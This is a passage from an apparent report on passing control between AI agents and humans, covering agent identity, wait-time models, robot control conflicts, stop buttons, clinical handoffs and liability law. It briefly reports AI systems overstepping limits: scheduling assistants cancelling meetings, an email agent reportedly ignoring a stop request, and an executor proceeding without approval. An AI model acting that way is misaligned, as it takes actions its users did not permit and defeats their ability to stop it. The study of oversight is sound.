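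A contract test and a drift test can give different results for the same replacement. If Gemma replaces GLM and compliance rises from 93.8 to 97.1 percent, Kang and colleagues' method reports drift. Under a contract that requires compliance, the new agent is more faithful to its identity than the old one. The contract provides a standard for distinguishing improvement from deterioration, which a before-and-after comparison lacks. But the contract has to be a good one, because an agent could also score highly by following a harmful contract. The benchmark also has not yet tested an agent before and after a model replacement, because each model started with a fresh installation.

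### One replaced model and one copied agent

Suppose the shop replaces Robin's model A with model B. Model A granted refunds in 95 of 100 test conversations about damaged goods, and model B granted them in 80. If repeat runs of model A vary by only two or three refunds, Robin's behavior has drifted. Under the lineage account, the agent is still Robin, provided the shop authorized the change and kept the records intact. If the shop's rules entitle exactly those 80 customers to a refund, model B follows Robin's contract better than model A did.

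Suppose the shop keeps model A, but a technician restores a backup of Robin on a second server and forgets to turn off the first. Both copies have the same model, memories and rules, so neither a behavioral test nor a test of the contract can tell them apart. But each copy may find the unpaid kettle refund among its tasks and pay it. The lineage account identifies which copy is allowed to act, and the authority epoch can block the second payment if the payment software checks the epoch.

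| Question | Evidence that answers it | After the model is replaced | After the agent is copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it act as it did before? | Repeated runs of the old and new versions | Perhaps not | Yes, at first |
| Does it meet its written standard? | Tests against the contract | Better or worse than before | Both copies do equally well |
| Which version may act for the shop? | Records of lineage and authority | The authorized successor | Only the copy with the current epoch |

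The two views answer different questions, though calling both accounts of "the same agent" makes them seem to compete. A customer who wants to know whether Robin will treat her as it did last month needs evidence about its behavior, and the shop could mislead her by truthfully saying that Robin's records are unbroken. A bank deciding which server may send payments needs evidence of authority, and it should not accept a perfect imitation of Robin as proof. Neither kind of evidence settles whether model B ought to keep model A's promise, which is a moral and legal question.

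The copied agent becomes harder to deal with over time. After a week on separate servers, the two Robins will have spoken to different customers and made different promises. Turning one off stops duplicate payments but discards a week of memories that some customers are relying on. Zhao and Zhao leave open how to merge memories that have diverged and how to coordinate copies that an operator wants to run at the same time.

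## When and how should control be passed?

Records of authority can show which controller may act, but not when one controller should pass control to another. A person may decide better than the agent, but may also be slow to answer or unavailable. Researchers who study adjustable autonomy treat the choice as a trade-off between the quality of a decision and the harm caused by delay.

### How long to wait for an answer

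Scerri and colleagues write a plan for passing control as a short string of symbols. H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, H, and waits for up to five minutes. If no answer comes, the agent, A, decides. To compare plans, they subtract the cost of waiting from the worth of the decision, and average over all the times at which an answer might arrive. A plan that waits up to T minutes has the expected value

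EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t)[Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T)[Q_A − W(T)]

Here p(t) is the probability density of an answer arriving at time t, and S(T) is the probability that none has arrived by time T. Q_H and Q_A are the values of the human's decision and the agent's, and W(t) is the value lost by waiting until t. The first term covers answers that arrive in time. The second covers cases in which no answer arrives by T and the agent then decides.

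Suppose a human decision is worth 10, the agent's is worth 6, and each minute of delay subtracts 0.5. The human is away with probability 0.3. Otherwise, the human answers after an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 4 minutes, so the chance that a human who is present answers in the next minute is the same however long the agent has waited.

An answer within T minutes has probability 0.7(1 − e^(−T/4)) and improves the decision by 4. The average wait is 0.3T + 2.8(1 − e^(−T/4)) minutes, and each of those minutes costs 0.5. Putting the two together gives

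EU(T) = 6 + 1.4(1 − e^(−T/4)) − 0.15T

The value is highest where its slope, 0.35e^(−T/4) − 0.15, is zero. This happens at T = 4 ln(7/3), or about 3.4 minutes.

| Longest wait (minutes) | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 0 (the agent decides alone) | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.25 |
| 3.4 | 6.29 |
| 5 | 6.25 |
| 8.1 | 6.00 |
| 15 | 5.12 |

The agent should stop waiting after 3.4 minutes without an answer, because by then the silence has lowered the chance that the human is present from 70 to 50 percent. A human who is present answers at a rate of one in four per minute, and an answer gains 4, so another minute of waiting gains an average of 1 if the human is present. With a 50 percent chance that the human is present, the expected gain is 0.5, which equals the loss from a minute's delay.

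If the human were certain to be there, the agent should wait as long as necessary, which would have an expected value of 8. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that when answers come at a constant rate and the harm from waiting does not accelerate, an agent that has asked should never take the decision back. The best plan in the example gains only 0.29 over deciding alone, so asking would not be worthwhile if the interruption harmed the person by more than that.

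### A five-minute limit in a real office

Scerri and colleagues found the weakness of a fixed limit through Electric Elves, a project in their own research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had a software assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered people for presentations. An early version learned from its user's past choices when to ask for a decision, but then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, so every request followed the strategy H(5)A, in which the user has five minutes to answer before the agent decides.

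Performance improved, but there were still some dramatic failures. One assistant canceled the group's weekly research meeting when time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a talk he was unwilling to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

Five minutes was the wrong limit for many of these decisions. Users took about five minutes on average to answer at their desks, about an hour on a handheld device, and about two days when deciding whether to give a talk. The stakes varied too. In the invented example, the best wait rises to 8.4 minutes if the agent's decision is worth only 1, perhaps because the agent might wrongly cancel an important meeting. If the agent's decision is worth more than about 7.1, the agent should decide without asking.

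The researchers replaced the fixed limit with a planner that looks ahead over possible sequences of actions, with their probabilities and penalties. The planner can also gain time, for instance by postponing the meeting before it asks. Suppose that in the example, a ten-minute postponement carries a penalty of 1 and waiting during it carries none. Postponing, waiting those ten minutes for an answer, and then deciding is worth about 7.6 to the agent, compared with the 6.29 it could get before.

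For a small meeting with the user at a desk, Scerri and colleagues calculated a value of 14.8 if the agent decided alone, 41.9 if it asked the user and then decided, and −277 if it waited indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was worth no more than deciding alone. A fixed plan is good enough where conditions hardly vary. For example, when choosing the speaker for the group's research meetings, three lines of code that asked a human and later decided closed the bidding within hours of the full planner.

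Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and their assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. None of the earlier serious mistakes recurred. The evidence comes from one research group, whose members included the system's designers, and no comparison group kept the old version. The planner also treated any answer from a human as correct, and the Waymo worker's "No" in Austin shows that this is unsafe. Some users began arriving a minute or two early so that the assistant would not treat them as late and postpone the meeting.

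### When either side can switch

In a mixed-initiative system, both the human and the software can switch control at any moment. Chiou and colleagues built one for a wheeled robot that an operator could drive by joypad or leave to navigate by itself. A route planner calculated how fast the robot would be moving toward its goal if nothing unexpected were in the way. The switching software compared this with the robot's actual speed. If the robot stayed much slower than expected, the software switched control between the operator and the robot, unless the robot was reversing, which probably meant someone was trying to free it.

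Sixteen people drove a simulated robot through a maze. At some points the researchers added noise to the robot's sensors, and at others they gave the operator puzzles to solve. The maze took 374 seconds on average when both the operator and the software could switch control, 392 when only the software could, and 418 when only the operator could. Operators also rated their workload lower when the software could switch control. However, the same people had done the operator-only runs seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

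A second experiment removed most of that problem by rotating the order of the conditions. Twelve people drove a real robot through a university building to search for stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims. They took 328 seconds on average when only they could switch, 350 when the software could too, and 366 when they had to drive manually throughout. Only the difference between the first and last figures was statistically clear.

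Chiou and colleagues blame a "conflict for control". When an operator drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, the software treated the detour as poor performance and switched to automatic navigation, and the operator switched back. Control changed 15 times per run on average, compared with 9 when only the operator could switch. The software had to wait a couple of seconds between its own switches, but this didn't prevent the conflict, because the operator and the software were still steering the robot toward different places.

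Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer. With twelve people, it is impossible to tell whether the switching slowed them down or slower drivers triggered more switching.

### Handing over where it would help

The robot's software measured how badly the current controller was doing and assumed that the other would do better. Many systems that oversee language-model agents work in a similar way. They estimate the probability that the agent will fail, and intervene when it crosses a threshold. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that this is the wrong quantity. Two tasks may each have an 82 percent chance of failure, but a stronger model might rescue one of them while the other is already beyond saving. The useful quantity is the benefit of the handover,

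τ = Q_handover − Q_continue

where each Q is the expected value of what follows, costs included. If the agent can also quit, the system should compare all three values. Scerri and colleagues' model already makes a comparison of this kind, but the designer has to supply the worth of each controller's decision. Zhang and colleagues tried to learn it from experience.

Ordinary records contain only the outcome of the choice somebody made. The researchers therefore replayed simulated household tasks to the same point several times, and from there let the agent continue, handed the task to an expert, or quit. They then trained two predictors of the same kind on the same information, one to predict failure and the other to predict how well a handover would turn out. The average loss compared with the best available choice was 0.51 for the first and 0.09 for the second.

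When a predictor put the risk of failure above 70 percent, handing over control was best in 46 percent of cases and quitting was best in 48 percent. More accurate probabilities would not distinguish the two groups. The researchers corrected one confidence score, reducing its average error from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on it did not improve because the correction left the ranking of cases unchanged.

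They also ran a live trial on 300 new tasks, in which small open-weight models could hand over to GPT-5.4. When predicted failure triggered the handover, the system handed over in 48 percent of tasks and succeeded in 37 percent. A controller trained on the outcomes of the different choices handed over in 35 percent and succeeded in 45 percent. Handing over every task gave a success rate of 40 percent.

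It is unclear how much of this improvement came from better handovers, because the controllers could also quit and may have made better decisions about when to do so. The scoring was harsh too, since a failure lost as many points as a success gained. After all deductions, the better controller scored only 0.03 more than one that quit every task at the start. The gains were also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the "handover" only meant that the same model checked its own answer, and one of these gains could have been due to chance. This fits the argument, because there is little benefit to predict when the new controller is no better than the old one.

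### Stopping an agent halfway through

People may also want control that the agent has not offered. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 software agents and distinguishes interruption from takeover. Interruption pauses or stops the agent. Takeover also lets the person act in the agent's place, for example by using the agent's browser or doing one step of its plan. If the person only interrupts the agent, nobody controls the task until someone resumes it.

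Some agents also have a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise the agent directly while it is on a sensitive site such as a bank's. Feng and colleagues warn that people who only watch may become complacent or distracted, as drivers do.

When someone presses a stop button, the software could abort the action under way at once, finish the current step, or try to undo what it has done. Feng and colleagues raise these options without choosing among them, and no single option would suit every action. Suppose a manager stops Robin, the shop's chat agent, just after it has sent a refund request to the bank but before it has marked the refund as paid. If the software aborts there, the next controller will see an unpaid refund and may pay it again. Finishing the step avoids this, but is the wrong choice if the manager pressed the button because the money was going to a thief. Undoing may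 work for a payment that the bank can recall, but not for an email that the customer has read.

Designers therefore need to choose a rule for each kind of action in advance. Whoever takes over also needs a list of actions still in doubt, including commands waiting to be sent. One such leftover command stopped the engine of the second Shadow drone. The software around the model should enforce the stop, because a model may ignore a typed request to stop, as Summer Yue's email agent reportedly did.

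Designers can also fix in advance the events that return control. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPILOT*, did this for language models that play video games. GPT-6.1 Sol typically took 6.1 seconds to choose a move, by which time its ship might be gone. In AutoPILOT, the model can write a short program that reads the screen and acts about every 0.4 seconds. Six events give control back to the model:

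- The program asks for help.
- The program finishes or crashes.
- A fixed list of keystrokes runs out.
- The game presents a choice, such as a shop menu.
- Most of the screen changes and then holds still.
- Two minutes pass.

The model can then keep the program, replace it or stop it. Whether the program keeps running in the meantime depends on the event. When the screen changes, the surrounding software stops the program first, because its plan may no longer fit. When the program requests help, it may keep playing while the model reads the reason. Losing the game is not one of the six events, so the program carries on into the next attempt, and the model learns of the loss only when one of those events returns control.

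Across 120 browser games played in real time, AutoPILOT succeeded in 68.6 percent of attempts, compared with 38.3 percent for an earlier system that made at most one move per call to the model. With the clock paused, it still led by 73.1 percent to 56.1 percent, so some of its advantage came from carrying out longer plans rather than from speed. However, a lost game restarts, so returning control late does far less harm there than it would on a road.

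### Agreeing on who has control

Both controllers need to know exactly when control has passed. Pilots who share a cockpit use a spoken exchange for this. American flight instructors teach the pilot giving up control to say, "You have the flight controls." The other pilot takes hold and replies, "I have the flight controls." The first pilot then repeats the opening words and looks to confirm that the other is flying before letting go.

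The second pilot's reply confirms that they heard, which guards against nobody flying the plane. The first pilot's repetition confirms that they heard the reply, so the two do not end up fighting over the controls. Both pilots briefly have their hands on the controls during the exchange, which is safer than leaving the controls unattended.

This exchange establishes who is flying, but it doesn't convey any information about the aircraft. The two pilots of the Army's Hunter drone could have completed it correctly while the autopilot was still off.

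### Shift changes in hospitals

Doctors going off shift have to pass on what they know about each patient. I-PASS, a standard format for doing this, takes its name from its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last part, the incoming doctor restates the main points.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) introduced I-PASS for trainee doctors in nine hospitals, along with training, observation by senior staff and a publicity campaign. Their paper, *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, covers 10,740 admissions of children during six months before the change and the same six calendar months after it.

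| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Unpreventable harm | 3.0 | 2.8 | No clear change |

If the program caused the whole difference, it prevented one case of harm for roughly every 70 admissions. Conversations between the doctors lengthened only from 2.4 to 2.5 minutes per patient.

The Hospitalist (2015), a magazine for hospital doctors, objected that a before-and-after study cannot establish cause. The study had no comparison hospitals, so another safety measure introduced at the same time could have produced the same figures. Such a coincidence is less likely because the hospitals started at staggered times, and because unpreventable harm, which better communication should not affect, barely changed. The doctors who classified the incidents also did not know which period each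 came from.

There are reasons for caution too. Those doctors initially agreed on only about 70 percent of classifications, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. Medication errors did not change, though one might have expected a better handoff to reduce them. Since the hospitals introduced everything together, the study can't separate the effect of the format from that of the training.

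Later studies give stronger evidence that staff can keep to the format than that patients benefit from it. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of nine targeted elements had improved 18 months later, but the rates of readmission, urinary infection and blood clots had not changed significantly. Many other things affect those rates, so the lack of significant change is only weak evidence that the format did no good.

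*Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, another before-and-after audit, reports that staff at a teaching hospital in Sudan also followed the format more closely after it was introduced. *One chance to get it right* cites a study in Argentine pediatric intensive care in which staff complied with each part more than 70 percent of the time and spent no more time per patient. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* describes the benefits for trainee doctors as clear but leaves open whether more experienced doctors will keep using the format.

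*Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients* did find fewer handover errors and fewer adverse events when one hospital used a different format, SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). It reports only an association, because the study compared two separate periods and was not randomized. Hospitals could get stronger evidence by randomizing the order in which their wards adopt a format.

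Software agents could easily use the receiver's restatement. Before gaining permission to act, the new controller would restate the task and its restrictions, and software or a person would check this against the original record. Restating the facts may not be enough, since the executor in Sun and colleagues' office tasks could acknowledge a missing approval and still go ahead. The new controller should therefore also state what it will not do until the missing condition is met.

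### Is the successor ready?

A well-briefed successor may still lack the means or the authority to take over. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) separates the ability to carry out a change from the authority to accept its remaining risks. In its example, an online order system gains a new status, "expired", for orders not paid for in time. Agents can quickly add the status throughout the code, but someone with authority over payments has to accept what will happen when a customer's money arrives after the order has expired. An organization should therefore name the person who can accept such risks before it tests whether a successor can do the work.

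Removing the current controller without warning can test whether a handover works in practice. The successor gets only the records, accounts and tools that would be available in a real emergency, and must find the current state, gain the necessary permissions, stop the agent and restore service.

Suppose the employee who supervises Robin at the shop is suddenly unreachable. A colleague first has to find out which model is running, which refunds Robin has promised and which payments are half finished. She then has to log in to the payment system through her own account, without using the absent employee's password. To stop Robin, she must stop every copy of it and confirm that the payment software now rejects their commands, for instance because their authority epoch is out of date. Finally, she has to resume answering customers, by hand or by restarting an earlier version of Robin, and check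 that one real refund goes through correctly.

A successor who can do only some of the four is in a difficult position. The pilot at Nogales gained control of the second console but did not learn that the engine had stopped, so he never tried to restart it. Someone who can stop Robin but does not know how to restore service may hesitate to stop it. The shop should also compare how long the successor takes with the damage Robin could do in the meantime. If the colleague needs twenty minutes to stop an agent that can pay a refund every few seconds, the shop needs a faster way to stop it or a lower limit on what it can pay out without approval.

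## Who is answerable when several hands produced the harm?

A crash after a handover usually has more than one human cause. At Nogales the pilot skipped the checklist, the manufacturer had given one lever two functions, and the pilot's supervisors had put him on shift before he finished his training on handovers. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

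Three accidents are useful tests of any answer because the main fault was different in each. In Austin in July 2025, the current controller acted badly. A Tesla remote operator took control of a stopped car and drove it over a curb into a fence. The pilot of the Army's Hunter drone inherited a danger because the autopilot was already switched off. At Nogales, the arrangement for transferring control was defective.

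### Can it be nobody's fault?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a machine can do harm for which no one is responsible. He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. If an operator uses a conventional machine as the manual directs and it still does harm, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that keeps learning after its sale changes the rules it acts on, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

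Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly, the commander did not choose the target, and it makes no sense to punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for its deaths, so he concluded armies should not use such weapons.

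The obvious reply to the gap argument is that people can be at fault for choosing to use an unpredictable machine. Sparrow accepted that officers answer for shells that sometimes miss, but he thought it unfair to extend this to a weapon that picks its own targets. The reply is stronger when someone has measured the risk. Suppose the online shop tests model B before letting it write Robin's replies, and finds that it wrongly refuses three refunds in every hundred. By using the model anyway, the shop accepts about that many wrongful refusals, even though it can't predict which customers will suffer them. The gap argument works better for kinds of failure that nobody had reason to test for.

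In the University of Bern's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), the philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss argues that an autonomous system could itself be responsible only if it were also aware of the good and bad consequences of its actions and made independent decisions. She doesn't believe current systems meet these conditions. Her colleague Sebastiano Panichella, who tests robots and drones, thinks one could argue that language models act independently, but he too places responsibility with the user or the manufacturer when something goes wrong.

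Somebody can owe an explanation for a harm even when nobody deserves blame for it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci made this point in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which separates gaps in culpability from gaps in accountability. An organization can close an accountability gap by deciding who must explain the harm, but that decision doesn't make anyone culpable.

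### Blame on the nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite problem, that blame lands on somebody too easily. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a term she explained in a 2019 article of that name, a human operator who had little control over a technology takes the blame for what it did, which protects the technology.

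One of Elish's cases is a handover from autopilot to pilots. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. Public discussion focused on the pilots' errors. Elish argued that this focus obscured the role of automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand.

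Her idea describes where blame tends to fall, but it does not establish that the nearest human is innocent. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. GMU CARE's *Agentic AI* (2026), a policy brief from a research center at George Mason University, describes the driver as the escalation point on paper but "unable to intervene in practice." That goes too far, because the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. The NTSB also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention.

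### Control without being the controller

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions that human control must meet for responsibility to follow from it. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, its behavior must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or operation who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

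Someone can meet these conditions without selecting any action at the time. A designer may have meaningful control over a car that is driving itself, while the person in the driver's seat, who can brake but does not know what the software will do next, may have none. The conditions are good at identifying bad arrangements. At Nogales, the second console responded to the position of a lever rather than to the pilot's wish to keep flying, so tracking failed. The pilot also did not understand the lever well enough to satisfy the tracing condition. But the conditions do not establish who should have fixed a system that fails them.

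In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm accepts that an automated car acts in a limited sense, but says that it does so in collaboration with humans who supervise it and can stop it. He compares this to an adult and a child who rob a bank on the adult's initiative. We hold the adult responsible even if the child does most of the work. The car's supervisor is mainly the owner when the owner must watch it, but the maker has a larger share of that role when it monitors and updates the car.

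This fits many handovers, including the shop's, because the shop can replace or switch off whatever is writing Robin's messages. It fits less well when the supposed supervisor cannot supervise, as when a driver gets control back one second before impact.

### Naming someone in advance

A different approach, long used in aviation, is to assign accountability before anything goes wrong. Under US rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has the final say over its operation, whoever is handling the controls. For software agents, GMU CARE recommends settling in advance when a person must check an action, what that person should be told and may decide, and how to proceed when nobody can be reached.

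The duties in a handover could be quite specific. The current controller answers for the actions they choose, the outgoing controller for reporting the machine's condition and any known danger, and a named manager for the procedure, equipment and training. The table compares how this approach and the others apply to the three accidents.

| Approach | Austin fence | Hunter's autopilot | Levers at Nogales |
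|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | No gap, because a person was steering | No gap, because people could have checked a switch | No gap, because the lever worked as designed |
| Moral crumple zone | Look at the operator's cameras and training before blaming the operator | Do not blame the second pilot just for being last | Do not let the pilot's error excuse the design |
| Meaningful human control | Trace to the operator, if properly trained, or to Tesla | Trace to whoever set the checks before control passed | Trace to the designers and those who put the pilot on shift |
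| Human as supervisor | The operator, with Tesla above | Whoever managed both crews | The operator of the drone and its manufacturer |
| Roles fixed in advance | The operator, for the steering | The outgoing crew, for reporting the autopilot's condition | The manager in charge of handovers |

The idea of a responsibility gap is the least useful one for these three accidents, because none of them involved a machine that had learned something unforeseen. Fixed roles give the most definite answers, but only because somebody has decided who is accountable, so an organization could choose the most junior person and deliberately create a moral crumple zone. The role is fair only if its holder has the time, information and authority to do what it requires. Elish's warning and the tracing condition both help to check this.

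What being answerable requires of the role-holder also matters. The pilot who flew the Hunter's takeoff may not have known that the autopilot was off. It would be reasonable to require the pilot to explain what the crew had checked, but not to punish the pilot for failing to report something they didn't know, unless checking was part of the job.

### How people divide blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues tested whether the public blames the human or the machine when a car kills a pedestrian (*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, 2018; final version 2020). In the stories they used, each shared car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian, while in others the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second did nothing.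 The analysis covered 786 people in the first experiment and, counting only those who read about shared cars, 382 and 586 in the other two.

When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, whether human or machine. When both did, people blamed the machine less than the human. These findings are based on average ratings from the second experiment. The machine's rating combines those for the car and its maker, and the human ratings are derived from the study's regression.

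| Who drove and who could intervene | Human's rating | Machine's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human drove, machine failed to intervene | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine drove, human failed to intervene | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine drove alone | – | 75.6 |

Adding a human who could have stepped in lowered the machine's rating by 16 points, even though the machine made the same mistake. A company could therefore reduce its blame by keeping a human in the loop, even one who can do little. Awad and colleagues found no sign that people thought the machine less competent than the human. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, so it does not hold for every kind of crash.

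A driver who had no real chance to act may be partly excused for a crash. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people take this into account. They gave 250 people one of five stories, with 50 people reading each. In every story, a car had driven itself successfully for a long time, then suddenly required the driver to take over, and crashed when the driver failed to. Depending on the story, the driver had been alert, choosing a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner, or daydreaming about a holiday.

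People in the study recognized that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to prevent the crash, but they did not blame the driver any less. In the study's model, the vehicle's responsibility was about 65 points below the driver's on a 100-point scale, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points below. They blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to read.

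This seems to support Elish strongly, since the human still got most of the blame even though a demand to take over at once is close to a defective handover. However, Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense that included legal and role responsibility, so some people may have meant only that the driver's job was to watch the road. The test of long distractions is also flawed, because the published wording for the long daydream says it lasted "a few seconds".

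By contrast, the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) reports a study led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University in which people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the human driver of a partly automated car. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies in which people also blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, even though some situations were harder for the machine.

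Franklin and colleagues' result is compatible with the earlier one because they compared a machine driver with a human driver, not two drivers sharing a car. Liu's finding is harder to reconcile with those of Awad and Beckers. The stories may have differed in who seemed to make the mistake, or people in different countries may judge differently. It is safer to conclude that blame depends heavily on how a story presents the second driver than to conclude that the public always favors one side.

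### Compensation under European law

Lawmakers can avoid some of these disputes by deciding who pays without deciding who deserves blame. In Germany, a vehicle's holder, the person or company that keeps and runs it, is strictly liable for harm from its operation, up to statutory limits. Strict liability means the victim does not have to prove that the holder did anything wrong.

If an automated car needs a person ready to take over, German law treats that person as the driver even while the automation is driving. The driver may look away but must take over when the system signals them to or when the need is obvious. After a crash, the law presumes that the driver was at fault, and the driver is liable unless they prove otherwise.

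A 2021 act also permits driverless cars in approved areas. According to the German law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021), each such vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a human who can switch it off and approve maneuvers it suggests but need not watch it constantly. Because the supervisor's duties differ from a driver's, the supervisor is not presumed to be at fault and is liable only under the general law of negligence. The holder is also liable for the fault of a supervisor it appoints, but it can then try to recover what it pays from the manufacturer.

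Suppose a technical supervisor in Germany approved a maneuver past a loading bus and a child was hurt. The family could claim from the holder whether the cause was the supervisor's mistake, a danger the automation had created earlier, or a badly worded question on the supervisor's screen. The cause would matter afterwards, when the holder tried to recover the money from somebody else. Under this arrangement a victim cannot lose a claim because of a handover, but a small operator may have to pay for a large manufacturer's mistake.

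The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers criminal liability as well as compensation. It defines a user-in-charge as someone who sits where they could take control of an approved self-driving car but is not controlling it. That person commits no offense through the way the car drives itself. Instead, a company designated as the authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator for the car's driving. The user loses this protection when they take control, or if the car formally asks them to take over (a "transition demand") and they have not responded by the end of the transition period. The user still has other duties, such as staying fit to drive.

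This removes one kind of moral crumple zone, because the state can't prosecute a person for driving that the car did. The protection depends largely on whether the transition period gives the slowest drivers enough time to take back control. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, so the protection was not due to reach ordinary drivers in 2026. A 2018 law already requires the insurer to compensate the victim when an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then pursue whoever was at fault.

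European Union law on defective products also allows claims against manufacturers. A directive adopted in 2024 explicitly treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 rules still govern older ones. Manufacturers usually have a defense if the defect did not exist when they sold the product. Under the new directive, they lose that defense if the defect comes from an update under their control or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety.

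A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then puts it back on the market or into service, is liable as its manufacturer. Suppose a firm buys delivery robots and replaces the model that steers them with one it chose itself. If the replacement counts as a substantial modification and causes a robot to injure someone, the firm may have to pay as though it had built the robot. If the original maker had installed the new model through an update, the maker would remain liable.

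The directive works well for defective handovers, since the design of a console or a takeover warning is part of a product, but poorly for a human controller's mistakes, because a careless remote worker is not a product defect. It covers injury, property damage and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so Robin's kettle customer could not use it to get her refund, which is a matter for contract law.

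### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In the United States, an injured person usually has to show that somebody was negligent or that a product was defective. A negligence claim fits a bad action by a controller, and an employer is normally liable when employees are careless at work. A product claim fits a bad design. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to weigh both kinds of fault in one crash.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and went 62, so he controlled the speed while Autopilot kept steering. A dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would not brake.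 About a minute later, he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 150 feet away. The car ran the stop sign and hit the Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

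McGee admitted that he had not been looking and that the driving was his responsibility. He also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. Each lockout returned control to a driver who was not paying attention, and he could undo it within moments, often by pulling over and shifting into Park and then into Drive. The owner's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere.

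Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to end the case before trial. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The plaintiffs also had to show that the defect was a substantial factor in their injuries, but it did not have to be the only factor or the main one.

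Judge Bloom ruled in June 2025 that a jury could find all this. She let the design and warning claims go ahead and dismissed the manufacturing and misrepresentation claims, as Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*. A commentator in Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that this was the first such case whose victim was not in the Tesla. In an earlier trial over a fatal crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury did not blame Tesla. Bystanders did not choose to rely on the automation, so a jury has no reason to hold the driver's conduct against them.

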